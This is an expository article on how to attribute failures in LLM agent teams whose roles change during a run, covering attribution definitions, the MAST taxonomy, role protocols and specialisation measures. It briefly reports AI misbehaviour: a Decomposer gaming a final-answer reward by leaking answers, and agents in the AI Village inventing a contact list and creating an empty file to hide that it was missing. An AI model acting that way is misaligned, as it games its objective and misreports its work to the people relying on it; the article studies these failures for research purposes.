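# Failure analysis in self-organising LLM agent teams, and how changing roles make failures harder to trace

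## Agent teams, roles and what it means to attribute a failure

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. Software gives the model an observation, the model chooses an action (a web search, a piece of code, a message), and the software carries it out and returns the result as the next observation. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), divides what happens in the loop into reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. Each agent has its own context (the text the model receives when it acts), its own tools, and an identifier that stays the same for the whole run. An agent team, or multi-agent system, is several agents working on one task, usually because the task needs more kinds of skill than one set of instructions can easily cover.

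Agent teams often fail. To work out which agent went wrong and where, investigators usually rely on the division of labour, meaning who was supposed to do what. Some teams now divide the labour themselves while they run and may divide it again partway through, in which case no single division of labour applies to the whole run.

A step is one recorded action by one agent: a message, a tool call or an edit. A run's trace is all of its steps in order. The 150 traces that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* averaged over 15,000 lines of text each.

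An agent's function is what it does in a given step, such as searching, calculating, checking or writing. Its role is a function together with the duties the team expects of whoever holds it. A reviewer who reads the code but doesn't mention an obvious bug has performed the function of reading but failed in the role of reviewer. A role also differs from a task, which Qi and colleagues define as the unit of work, while a role is the position from which an agent does it. Many teams run every agent on the same underlying model, so the programmer and the tester differ only in their instructions. This is a large part of why roles can change so easily, since an agent needs only a different prompt to take on a new one.

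### Three ways for a team to get its roles

In the oldest arrangement, a designer fixes the roles before the run. ChatDev simulates a software company, with a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester who work through design, coding and testing in that order. MetaGPT similarly writes standard operating procedures into the agents' prompts. Magentic-One, a general-purpose team, has five hand-built agents with specialities such as operating a web browser or navigating local files. If a bug gets past a team like ChatDev, the analyst knows before opening the trace which agent should have caught it.

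Other teams have a coordinating agent or program that assigns new roles for each task. CaptainAgent builds a new team for every question and gives its agents names, prompts and tools that suit the question. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested a version of this in an experiment of more than 20,000 task runs. In her Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and assigns a role and a phase of work to each of the other agents, which then work in parallel. Roles in these teams differ from run to run, but the assignments are still in one place, where the analyst can look them up.

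In a self-organising team the agents choose or negotiate their roles while running. Dochkina's experiment included several protocols of this kind, and they differ a good deal in how much the agents know when they choose:

- Under Broadcast, every agent announces the role it intends to take, and then all of them make a final choice in light of the announcements.
- Under Sequential, the agents act in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role for itself or sits the task out.
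- Under Shared, all the agents choose at the same moment, with only a memory of who did what on earlier tasks.

Only Broadcast involves anything much like negotiation. The other two also count as self-organising because each agent chooses its own role. Sequential produced the best work in Dochkina's comparison, as judged by a separate LLM, which gives a practical reason to build such teams.

Dochkina draws the main distinction differently, grouping the coordinator with the designer because both impose structure on the agents from outside. For failure analysis, it is probably more useful to distinguish teams by whether the analyst can consult an authoritative role assignment. A coordinator provides one, but when agents select their own roles, the analyst has only what each agent happened to announce.

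### What attribution is for

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe how engineers ordinarily use it during development. They run the team on a benchmark, look through the failures by hand to see which component caused them, change that component, and run the benchmark again. Without attribution, they would know that the team scored badly but not which component to change.

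Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's chief product officer agent was ending conversations without the chief executive's agreement. They changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% gain in task success without changing the model. Separately, they added a step that checked the program against the task's overall objective, which gained 15.6%. The first repair worked because ChatDev has a fixed chief product officer role. A self-organising team may never produce that role again, so a repair has to change something more general, such as the instructions all the agents share, the protocol by which they choose roles, or the model.

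The interpretability of a team is how well a person can explain its result from its trace. In AI research, the word more often refers to reading a single model's internal activations. Manus, a closed commercial platform that outsiders suspect of running several agents, has very low interpretability in the first sense. Cemri and colleagues found that it solved 60% of their programming problems, but they left it out of their failure dataset because the platform may not give access to the full traces they needed to explain why it failed on the other 40%.

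### The decisive error

A failed run usually contains more than one mistake, so attributing the failure requires a rule for choosing among them. Much of the later work starts from the definition by Zhang and colleagues.

They consider a team whose agents take turns. At each time t the run is in some state sₜ, and one agent takes an action aₜ. The trajectory, written τ, is the whole run set out as alternating states and actions, up to the final time T:

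τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

φ(t) is the one agent active at time t. Z(τ) is 1 if the team failed and 0 if it succeeded. A mistake is a pair (i, t), where agent i was active at time t and its action was wrong.

Now take a failed run and correct a single mistake. Everything before time t stays as it was, a correct action ãₜ replaces aₜ, and the later actions change accordingly. Zhang and colleagues call this the intervention. Write τ(i, t) for the run that comes out of it. The indicator Δ marks whether the correction rescued the run:

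Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

Any mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error, and C(τ) is the set of these errors. Because there may be several, Zhang and colleagues pick the one with the smallest t. The agent that made this error is responsible for the failure, and t is the decisive step.

An invented example may help. A team has to report how fast a company's revenue grew last year. At step 3 agent A copies a figure from the wrong year. At step 5 agent B calculates the growth rate from that figure, and does the sum correctly. At step 8 agent C checks the answer and approves it. Correcting step 3 rescues the run. Correcting step 8 may rescue it too, since a rejection would send the team back to look again. Step 5 contains no mistake, given what B had to work with. So (A, 3) and (C, 8) both qualify, and the earliest-step rule picks A. (A rule that blamed the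 checker for the missed check would pick C, and to apply it one would have to know that C was the checker.)

The indices in the definition refer to agents, and it doesn't mention roles, so on paper it applies to a self-organising team without any change. Roles still matter when a person has to decide whether an action was a mistake and what the correct action would have been, because both judgements often depend on what the agent was supposed to be doing.

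Dochkina's Sequential protocol satisfies the turn-taking assumption, but Broadcast, Shared and Coordinator do not. Agents act in parallel under Broadcast and Shared, as do the workers under Coordinator, so there is no single φ(t). An analyst can put simultaneous actions into some order, but which action counts as "earliest" then depends partly on the order the analyst chose.

The intervention is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This could mean that the team is re-run from the corrected action, or that a person rewrites the later steps by hand so that they follow properly from the correction. The two readings can give different answers. In a re-run, the agents may fail again for an unrelated reason, and because model outputs are partly random, the same correction may lead to success on one attempt and not on the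 next. If a person instead makes every later step correct, the run will almost always succeed, so the earliest decisive error becomes the earliest mistake of any kind.

Blaming the first mistake in a trace would be a poor guide to repairs, because mistakes are common even in runs that go well. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after seeing each other's. They took 500 debates that ended in the right answer and had a model label the errors without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. The two groups differed mostly in whether the agents recovered. A wrong framing of the question persisted in 8% of the successes and 60% of the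 failures. Debates involve little division of labour, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other teams. Still, these results make it hard to treat the first mistake as the cause of a failure by default.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues' labels come from three experts who read 184 failure logs from CaptainAgent teams and Magentic-One, without re-running anything. The work took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations before discussion. The written guideline also departs from the formula, because when several agents had made mistakes, it told the experts to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, even if another agent had erred earlier. People use these labels, known as the Who&When dataset, to score automated attribution. The automated methods in the original study found the right agent far more often than the right step.

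### MAST: a vocabulary for kinds of failure

Knowing which agent caused a failure and when doesn't tell us what kind of failure it was. The most widely used vocabulary for describing kinds of failure is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, developed by Cemri and colleagues. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the 150 traces mentioned above, which came from five systems (ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld and AG2), and noted the failures they saw without starting from a list. Three annotators then labelled traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions together after each round.

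By the end, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement presumably arose because the three people had settled the definitions together. Another round of human labelling, on two systems not used to build the taxonomy, gave a kappa of 0.79, which is still good.

Cemri and colleagues next had an LLM, OpenAI's o1, apply the labels at scale. Given a few worked examples, it agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77 (0.58 without the examples). The resulting dataset covers 1,642 traces from seven systems. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

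| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The team breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out | 2.8% |
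| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when it should ask | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work wanders off the objective | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
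| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | Good advice goes unused | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent concludes one thing and does another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends too early | 6.2% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Checking is missing or partial | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check takes place and is wrong | 9.1% |

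The shares add up to about 100%. Since one trace can carry several labels, they appear to be shares of all failure labels, not the proportion of traces in which each failure occurs.

The mix depends heavily on how someone built the team. On the same programming problems MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, and 1.56 times as many in verification. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a 2026 taxonomy of teams whose agents keep private state, goes further. It points out that MAST comes from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace, and argues that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three make up about a fifth of the MAST labels. (For step repetition the claim seems too strong, since an agent can presumably repeat itself inside its own context.)

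The 1.5% for disobeying a role can leave out other failures that involve roles, so it doesn't show that roles hardly matter to failure. An agent that skips a check it was supposed to make has also failed in its role, but annotators can record that under verification. In every system Cemri and colleagues describe, the roles came from the system's design, which gave the annotators a specification to compare the behaviour with. When agents write their own roles during the run, it isn't obvious what would count as disobeying one, and the 1.5% doesn't estimate how often it would happen.

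## How roles form and change during a run, and how to measure it

An agent in a self-organising team picks its role based on what it can see at the time, which depends on the team's protocol. An agent that sees a colleague's finished budget has little reason to write another, but one that sees only the task may well write the same budget as three others. Dochkina compared four protocols using the same tasks and model.

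### What an agent sees when it picks a role

One of her example tasks is to plan a company's move to a zero-trust network, where users and devices are no longer trusted just because they are inside the network.

Under Coordinator, agent 0 assigns all the roles before the others start work, so none of them can adjust to what another agent produces.

Under Sequential, the first agent has only the task, while the fifth also has the finished work of the four agents before it. If that work includes a network design but no costs, the fifth agent can work out the costs. If nothing useful seems to be missing, it can abstain.

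Under Broadcast, each agent learns from the announcements which roles the others intend to take, but not which they will finally choose. If three agents announce that they will be the security architect, each knows about the clash but not who will give way, so all three may switch roles, or none may.

Under Shared, an agent's memory of earlier tasks tells it nothing about what the others are choosing on this one.

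| Protocol | What an agent has when its role is settled | Model calls for N agents | Quality, 8 agents (GPT-4.1-mini) | Quality, 16 agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | An assignment from agent 0 | N + 1 | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Finished work of all earlier agents | N | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Everyone's stated intentions | 2N | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | Role history from earlier tasks | N | 0.503 | not reported |

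The LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. Quality is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. Sequential beat Shared by 44% in the eight-agent pilot. With 16 agents, it beat Coordinator by 14% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by about 12% on both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is better information than intentions, which may change, or history, which may not apply to the current task. This seems plausible, but unlike the other protocols, Sequential also lets later agents build on the earlier work, which might improve the answer even if it didn't help them choose their roles.

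Another of her comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of role choice. Eight agents either had fixed roles or chose their own. Free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Yet GLM-5 scored higher under Sequential than under Coordinator, which suggests that much of Sequential's advantage comes from seeing earlier work. Dochkina interprets the result as a capability threshold, below which agents do better with fixed roles.

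In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), self-organising teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their own best member on machine-learning benchmarks. The earlier findings in this section don't show that a self-organising team beats a single strong agent.

### How much the roles changed

Dochkina counted 5,006 different role names in runs with eight agents. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents under Sequential made at most 160 role choices and used 115 different names. Her role stability index was close to zero, which she takes to mean that agents reinvent their specialisation for each task.

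The paper gives no formula for the index, so other researchers can't compute it for their own teams. The count of role names is also hard to interpret. "Security architect" and "lead security architect" count as two roles even if the agents did identical work. Moving from eight agents to 64 added only four names, for a total of 5,010, but it's hard to say what that means without knowing how many choices produced each total.

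A more basic limit is that Sequential and Shared use N model calls for N agents, so each agent acts once per task and cannot drop its role partway through. Only Broadcast gives an agent a second call, in which it can depart from the role it announced. The 5,006 names therefore mostly reflect changes between runs, not during them.

Agents also declined to take any role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 8.6% of cases and GLM-5 in 0.8%. In one Sequential experiment, according to the text, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw. That would be 63%, but the figure caption gives 38%, so one of the two is presumably an error.

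Roles behaved very differently when agents carried skills forward. In an earlier part of the same experiment, agents built up skill profiles over time and received subtasks according to their competence. The stability index was 0.750 with four agents and 0.906 with 64. The agents weren't quite choosing their own roles, because the system matched them to subtasks. However, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated society in which a division of labour formed without central coordination and then remained stable. Its lock-in score levelled off at 0.972 when the agents had symmetric skills and reached 0.985, more quickly, when their skills were complementary. Roles in a self-organising team are therefore not always fluid. How fluid they are probably depends a lot on what the agents retain from one task to the next.

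Dochkina's single-author study uses synthetic tasks. She acknowledges that LLM judges may favour longer answers, and that the judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between parts of the experiment, so scores from different parts aren't directly comparable. The ranking of the protocols holds within each part, but I would put less weight on the exact percentages.

### Five changes that are easy to confuse

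The invented team from the previous section can show how a division of labour may shift. Agent A copies figures from company accounts, B calculates the growth rate, and C checks the answer.

- Renaming: C starts to call itself "quality lead" and goes on checking as before. Only the name has changed.
- Switching: C announces that it will write the summary, and B takes over the checking. Both agents' functions change along with their roles, and the trace contains the announcement.
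- Overlap: B and C both check the answer. This may be deliberate, as a second check is often worth having, or it may happen because neither knows what the other is doing.
- A lapsed role: C moves to writing and nobody takes over the checking. The team still needs the check, but no agent has the duty.
- Role drift: C still goes by "checker" but has begun producing its own growth figures and no longer compares B's with the accounts.

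These changes can occur together. If C drifts into calculating, the checking role has lapsed in practice, even though the role names still include a checker. Counting role names detects renaming and switching but does not distinguish between them, and it misses role drift.

### Role drift when only the final answer counts

The most detailed evidence on role drift comes from systems whose designers had fixed the roles. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small pipelines of language models, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

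In the retrieval pipeline, one model writes a search query, a search tool fetches a passage from Wikipedia, and a second model, the Reader, answers a yes/no question from that passage. To test whether the Reader used the passage, the researchers replaced it with one implying the opposite answer. For example, when the question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the replacement passage put Mount Diablo in Nevada. Ignoring the passage would produce the altered answer about 51% of the time. The Reader gave that answer 86% of the time before training and 54% or 59% of the time afterwards (the paper gives both figures). The Reader's accuracy on the ordinary questions rose during training because it had learned to answer from memory.

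The other pipeline has a Decomposer, which is meant to split a hard question into simpler ones, and a much smaller Solver, which is meant to answer them. During training, the Decomposer began to put the answer into its sub-questions, so the Solver only had to copy it. The share of sub-questions containing the answer rose from 14% to 60%, and tripled within one pass through the training data. The drift was gradual in the retrieval pipeline.

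Cao and colleagues' remedy, the Role Anchor, starts by measuring what a role prompt does to a model. Let v be a possible next token (a word or part of a word), h the text so far, s_r the role prompt and s₀ a neutral prompt without the role. The effect of the role on that token is

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, s_r) − log p(v | h, s₀)

If the role prompt raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, u is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. A negative u means the role makes the token less likely. Adding the same amount to u for every token would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the method subtracts the average u over the most likely tokens. It then penalises the squared difference between the current centred effect and its value before training, with a setting called λ controlling the size of the penalty. The model can still change its predictions as it learns, provided the role prompt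 keeps shifting them in the same directions by about the same amount.

| Pipeline | Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Retrieval | Reader follows altered evidence | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Decomposition | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposition | Sub-questions containing the answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The anchor kept both models in their roles but lowered accuracy, by a modest amount for retrieval and a very large amount for decomposition. In the decomposition pipeline, it removed 86% of the improvement from training (with a spread of 19 percentage points across three repetitions). Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement had come from the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

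That conclusion is probably broadly right, but the 86% may be too high, because the anchor could also have blocked some legitimate learning. Across the λ settings, accuracy on decomposition fell at middling values and then recovered to 0.35 at the strongest, even though the Decomposer was leaking fewer answers. So at least some of the loss at weaker settings wasn't an unavoidable result of staying in role. On retrieval, the lightest setting appeared to improve both role-keeping and accuracy, which was 0.41 against 0.34 without the anchor. But the unanchored system scored 0.447 in the main comparison, so the apparent gain in accuracy may only reflect a weak baseline.

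The method requires access to a model's weights and token probabilities, which rules out models available only through a commercial interface. It also requires a fixed role prompt that worked properly before training, which a self-organising team doesn't have if its agents write new roles for each task.

Agents can also drift from their roles without training. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) found that, in conversations between prompted agents, departures from an agent's own role correlated with movement towards other agents' functions (0.76). In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied long dialogues between two agents, one of which played a client with an assigned persona. They asked the client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, and measured how much the answers changed. Some agents also began to echo their partners. When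 the software relabelled each message as coming from "self" or "partner" before showing it to an agent, drift fell with all three models tested, and human reviewers found no remaining echoing.

Repeated questions are a useful test on a live team, but an analyst who arrives after the failure usually has only the trace.

### When agents become consistently different

Agents that start from the same model may come to behave differently, and the difference may not last. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested this with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the group's total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total tends to swing back and forth past the target, so it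 helps if some respond differently.

Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, all the agents had the same instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third condition, the agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and how to complement them.

Riedl calculated how far each guess was from an equal share of the target. If the target is 200, an equal share is 20, and a guess of 14 scores −6. He then fitted three statistical models to each group. The first allowed only for changes from round to round. The second added constant differences between agents, such as one regularly guessing low, and the third also allowed agents to change at different rates. If a model with agent differences fits significantly better, knowing an agent's identifier helps to predict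 its guesses.

More groups showed such differences when agents had personas, and still more did when agents also had to think about the others. Riedl attributes the differences in the plain condition to random variation and temporary drift. With personas, the differences persisted, and some agents cited their invented backgrounds, including one that compared the game to herding cattle. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the typical pattern as some agents consistently guessing lower than others.

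A group counted as differentiated if either of two tests was significant at the 5% level, so up to about one group in ten could qualify by chance. Agents that only learn at different speeds can also appear to have distinct identities. Riedl checked for this and found both distinct identities and different learning speeds, with agents' rates of change differing significantly in 32% of groups. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

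The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a persona can make an agent's behaviour more consistent over a run. But it covers only one simple game, and a habit of guessing low is very different from a role with duties. The overall success rate didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so consistent differences between agents didn't by themselves make the groups better at the task.

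### Measuring roles from what agents do

*MorphAgent* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to score roles in self-organising teams, uses profiles that agents write about themselves. Each agent revises its profile in response to three scores. Role clarity combines the profile's grammatical complexity, variety of vocabulary and mentions of relevant skills. Role differentiation is the average dissimilarity between agents' profiles, and task-role alignment measures how well the profiles match the task.

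All three scores are calculated from text, and an agent can write a clear profile without acting on it. In a case study, agents that had all been writing code ended up dividing the work into coordination, development and debugging, with a differentiation score of 0.5051. The formula passes the average dissimilarity between profiles through a sigmoid. If this is the standard sigmoid, which maps zero to 0.5, identical profiles would score 0.5, so these agents' profiles were almost the same. Optimising for differentiation alone reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on programming problems from 50.67% to 41.66%, while using all three scores together raised it slightly, to 52.00%.

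It is usually better to measure what agents do. Suppose someone has labelled every step in a trace with the agent's identifier and its function. The entropy of an agent's functions then measures how varied its work was:

H(a) = −Σ_f p(f | a) log₂ p(f | a)

Here p(f | a) is the share of agent a's steps that went to function f. An agent that only checks has an entropy of 0. An agent with 8 checking steps and 2 writing steps has an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. With 5 of each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two functions.

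Entropy describes one agent at a time, so it can't show whether a team has divided its work. Two agents that only check both score 0, as do a specialist checker and a specialist writer. Mutual information distinguishes these cases:

I(A; F) = Σ_a Σ_f p(a, f) log₂ [ p(a, f) / (p(a) p(f)) ]

p(a, f) is the share of all the team's steps in which agent a performed function f, while p(a) and p(f) are the overall shares for that agent and that function. The result is the number of bits that knowing who acted tells you about what they did. If two equally active agents have separate functions, it is 1 bit. If each does half of both functions, it is 0. If one does 8 checks and 2 writing steps and the other does the reverse, it is about 0.28 bits, so even a fairly strong tendency to specialise can give a low score.

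Biologists use the same idea to study division of labour in animals. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, a study of cichlid fish, uses a normalised version so that groups of different sizes are comparable. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, on wasps, also separates how well the individual predicts the task from how well the task predicts the individual. The distinction is useful for agent teams. If two agents only write and a third only checks, you can infer a step's function from the agent that performed it, but a writing step could have come from either of two agents.

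Dividing mutual information by its maximum can give a perfect score even when one agent does nearly all the work, a drawback that *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) points out for groups of image models. For example, if one agent does 98 writing steps and another does 2 checks, the normalised score is 1. The study therefore adds a utilisation score, the entropy of the workload across agents divided by its highest possible value, which is only 0.14 in this example.

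Neither entropy nor mutual information depends on the order in which agents take on roles. Suppose A checks for five steps and then writes for five, while B writes first and then checks. The two agents divide the labour perfectly throughout and swap roles once. Over the whole run, however, each has an entropy of 1 bit and the mutual information between agent and role is 0, as if there had been no division of labour. Within each half, the mutual information is 1 bit. An analyst should therefore calculate mutual information over successive stretches of the run as well as over the whole.

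Another option is to count how often agents repeat their previous function. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, a simulation of social insects, uses this measure for two tasks:

D = q̄ / (p₁² + p₂²) − 1

q̄ is the average probability that an individual does the same task twice in a row, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the group's work that go to each task. A value of 0 means that individuals choose at random, and −1 that they switch every time. For A and B above, eight of each agent's nine transitions repeat the previous function, so D is about 0.78. If they had alternated at every step, their entropies would have been the same but D would have been −1.

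In stretches with few steps, chance patterns look like specialisation, and estimates of mutual information come out too high. For five agents, six functions and 40 steps, the standard approximation puts the excess at about 0.36 bits. Riedl deals with the same problem by adding half a count to every category and comparing his results with shuffled data. An analyst can similarly shuffle the agent identifiers many times, recalculate the score each time, and subtract the median of the shuffled scores from the real score.

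These measures are also poor at detecting a lapsed role, because the remaining work may still be perfectly divided when nobody checks anything. Counting how often each function occurs in each stretch of the run is enough to show that the checks stopped. To detect role drift, the analyst has to compare the functions an agent performed with the role it claimed at the time.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) includes mutual information between agents and task types as one of 12 components in an index of team stability. The definition is reasonable, but the data come from simulated workflows. The paper's main results, such as drift appearing after a median of 73 interactions, depend on how the simulation was set up and aren't evidence of how quickly real teams drift.

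These measures depend on the labels used. The share of agents that look like specialists can range from almost none with very broad categories to almost all with very fine ones. Role names that agents invent make especially poor labels. Sixteen agents with sixteen different names and one step each would show 4 bits of mutual information, the maximum possible, even if they had all written the same code.

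## Why changing roles make failures harder to explain

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, have to write a market report with its figures in dollars, and they choose their own work as they go.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Finds the size of the market, €40m a year, and an exchange rate of $1.10 per euro |
| 2 | C | Announces that it will check the figures |
| 3 | C | Compares A's two figures with their sources and confirms them |
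| 4 | B | Converts the market size to dollars by dividing, which gives $36.4m |
| 5 | A | Writes the section on market size, using B's figure |
| 6 | C | Sees that a section on competitors is missing and announces that it will write it |
| 7 | C | Writes the section on competitors |
| 8 | A | Puts the sections together |
| 9 | D | Publishes the report |

B should have multiplied €40m by $1.10 per euro to get $44m, so the published figure is $7.6m too low. C never checked the conversion, and nobody took over the checking when C switched to writing at step 6.

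### One failure, several verdicts

Zhang and colleagues define the responsible agent as the one that made the earliest decisive error. Correcting step 4 puts the right figure in the report, and nothing before step 4 was wrong, so B is responsible, whatever role it had.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a role-aware rule to TraceElephant, their collection of 220 annotated failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent (a single agent that repairs software). Under this rule, an early mistake isn't decisive if the run can still recover from it and a later agent, such as a verifier or an orchestrator, has the explicit duty to find and correct such mistakes. The decisive step is then the one where that agent fails to do so. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. The rule holds the verifier responsible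 because the run could still have succeeded until then.

In the market report, B's mistake was recoverable at first, since C had said it would check the figures. After that, the verdict depends on what C's move at step 6 did to its duty:

| If the team's understanding was that... | Responsible |
|---|---|
| an agent keeps a duty until another agent accepts it | C, at step 6 |
| whoever publishes must make sure that someone has checked the report | D, at step 9 |
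| a duty ends when its holder announces other work | Nobody |

To apply the rule, an analyst has to know who had the duty to check at each moment. The nine actions are the same in every row, so they can't show this on their own. In the last row, no agent missed a check it was responsible for. An analyst could instead choose B, or the step at which the last chance to check was lost, but Chen and colleagues don't discuss duties that end partway through a run.

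The verdicts also lead to different repairs. If B is responsible, the team needs a calculator or better instructions for converting currencies. If C is responsible, agents should have to find a successor before they leave a duty. If D is responsible, publication should require a completed check. If nobody is responsible, the protocol needs to change so that a team can't continue without a checker.

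Chen and colleagues also give a formal definition, which doesn't mention duties. Let τ≤t be the trace up to and including step t, and F(τ≤t) the set of feasible ways for the run to continue from there. Ω is 1 if the completed run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and ⊕ joins two parts of a run. The decisive step is

t* = min { t : Ω(τ≤t ⊕ τ′) = 0 for every τ′ in F(τ≤t) }

The formula selects the first step after which the run can no longer succeed. Taken literally, this makes D responsible at step 9 whatever the team's understanding was, because D could still have spotted the error just before publishing. Even in the verifier example, the formula selects the verifier only if no later agent could have caught the invented fact. The formula gives the role-aware rule only if we exclude continuations in which an agent with no duty to check happens to find the error, so which continuations count as "feasible"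 depends on the agents' duties.

It seems reasonable to exclude cases where a later agent happens to correct an earlier error, as they are probably rare. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. Later agents in that pipeline corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

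Teams with fixed roles can also have failures with several defensible explanations. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this is common, and that benchmarks with a single correct answer therefore make automated attribution look worse than it is. Role changes add disagreement about what each agent's duties were, which can remain even when everyone agrees on what each agent did and which rule to apply.

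### Three ways for attribution to fail

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their report at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguish three ways in which the search for a cause can fail:

- Traceability: parts of the run are missing from the record or scattered across separate logs.
- Classification: investigators have a complete record but can't easily tell which step was decisive.
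- Diffuse causation: there is no decisive step to find, because many actions, each reasonable by itself, combined to cause the harm.

They treat traceability and classification as problems that better record-keeping can solve. This is a little odd for classification, since their definition assumes the record is already complete, but it makes more sense if "complete" means only that the record contains every action. A trace can include every message and tool call without showing which agent had which duty. Adding the duties would make some decisive steps much easier to identify, but a record can only include duties that the team settled.

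Role changes can contribute to all three kinds of failure. The explanations below are mostly arguments about how attribution works, and most of the relevant measurements come from teams whose agents did not renegotiate their roles during a run.

### Duties missing from the record

The trace records which agent took a wrong action, but it has no entry for a missing check, so an analyst can only connect the omission to an agent by knowing which agent should have made the check. In ChatDev, the analyst can get this from the design. In the market report, the analyst has to rely on one announcement at step 2 and guess how long it remained in force. If the record doesn't include the agents' duties, the analyst can't trace omissions to the agents responsible, even with a complete log of actions.

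Omissions aren't rare. Missing or incomplete verification accounts for 8.2% of the MAST labels, all of them from teams with designed roles.

Reid and colleagues describe a real case with a similar ambiguity. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, four agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and the team spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. By the earliest-error rule, o3 is responsible. Under the role-aware rule, the answer depends on whether a request to look something up also creates a duty to report that it isn't there. Most people would probably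 say it does, but nobody had written this down.

The usual procedures for labelling failures don't handle omissions well either. Zhang and colleagues told their experts to choose a single agent, even if none had made an obvious mistake, and to pick one of that agent's own steps as the decisive one. For a missing check, the experts had to pick a step at which the agent was doing something else. One of the automated methods goes through the log and asks a model at each point whether the latest action contains an error. It can easily miss a check that never happened, because there is no action to ask about.

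The same gap in the record makes it hard to apply the MAST category of disobeying a role specification. C had said that it would check the figures, but not which ones, how thoroughly or for how long. If it had promised to check every figure before publication, that promise would have served as a specification, and C would have disobeyed it. A role name such as "figures lead" would give the analyst almost nothing to compare with C's behaviour.

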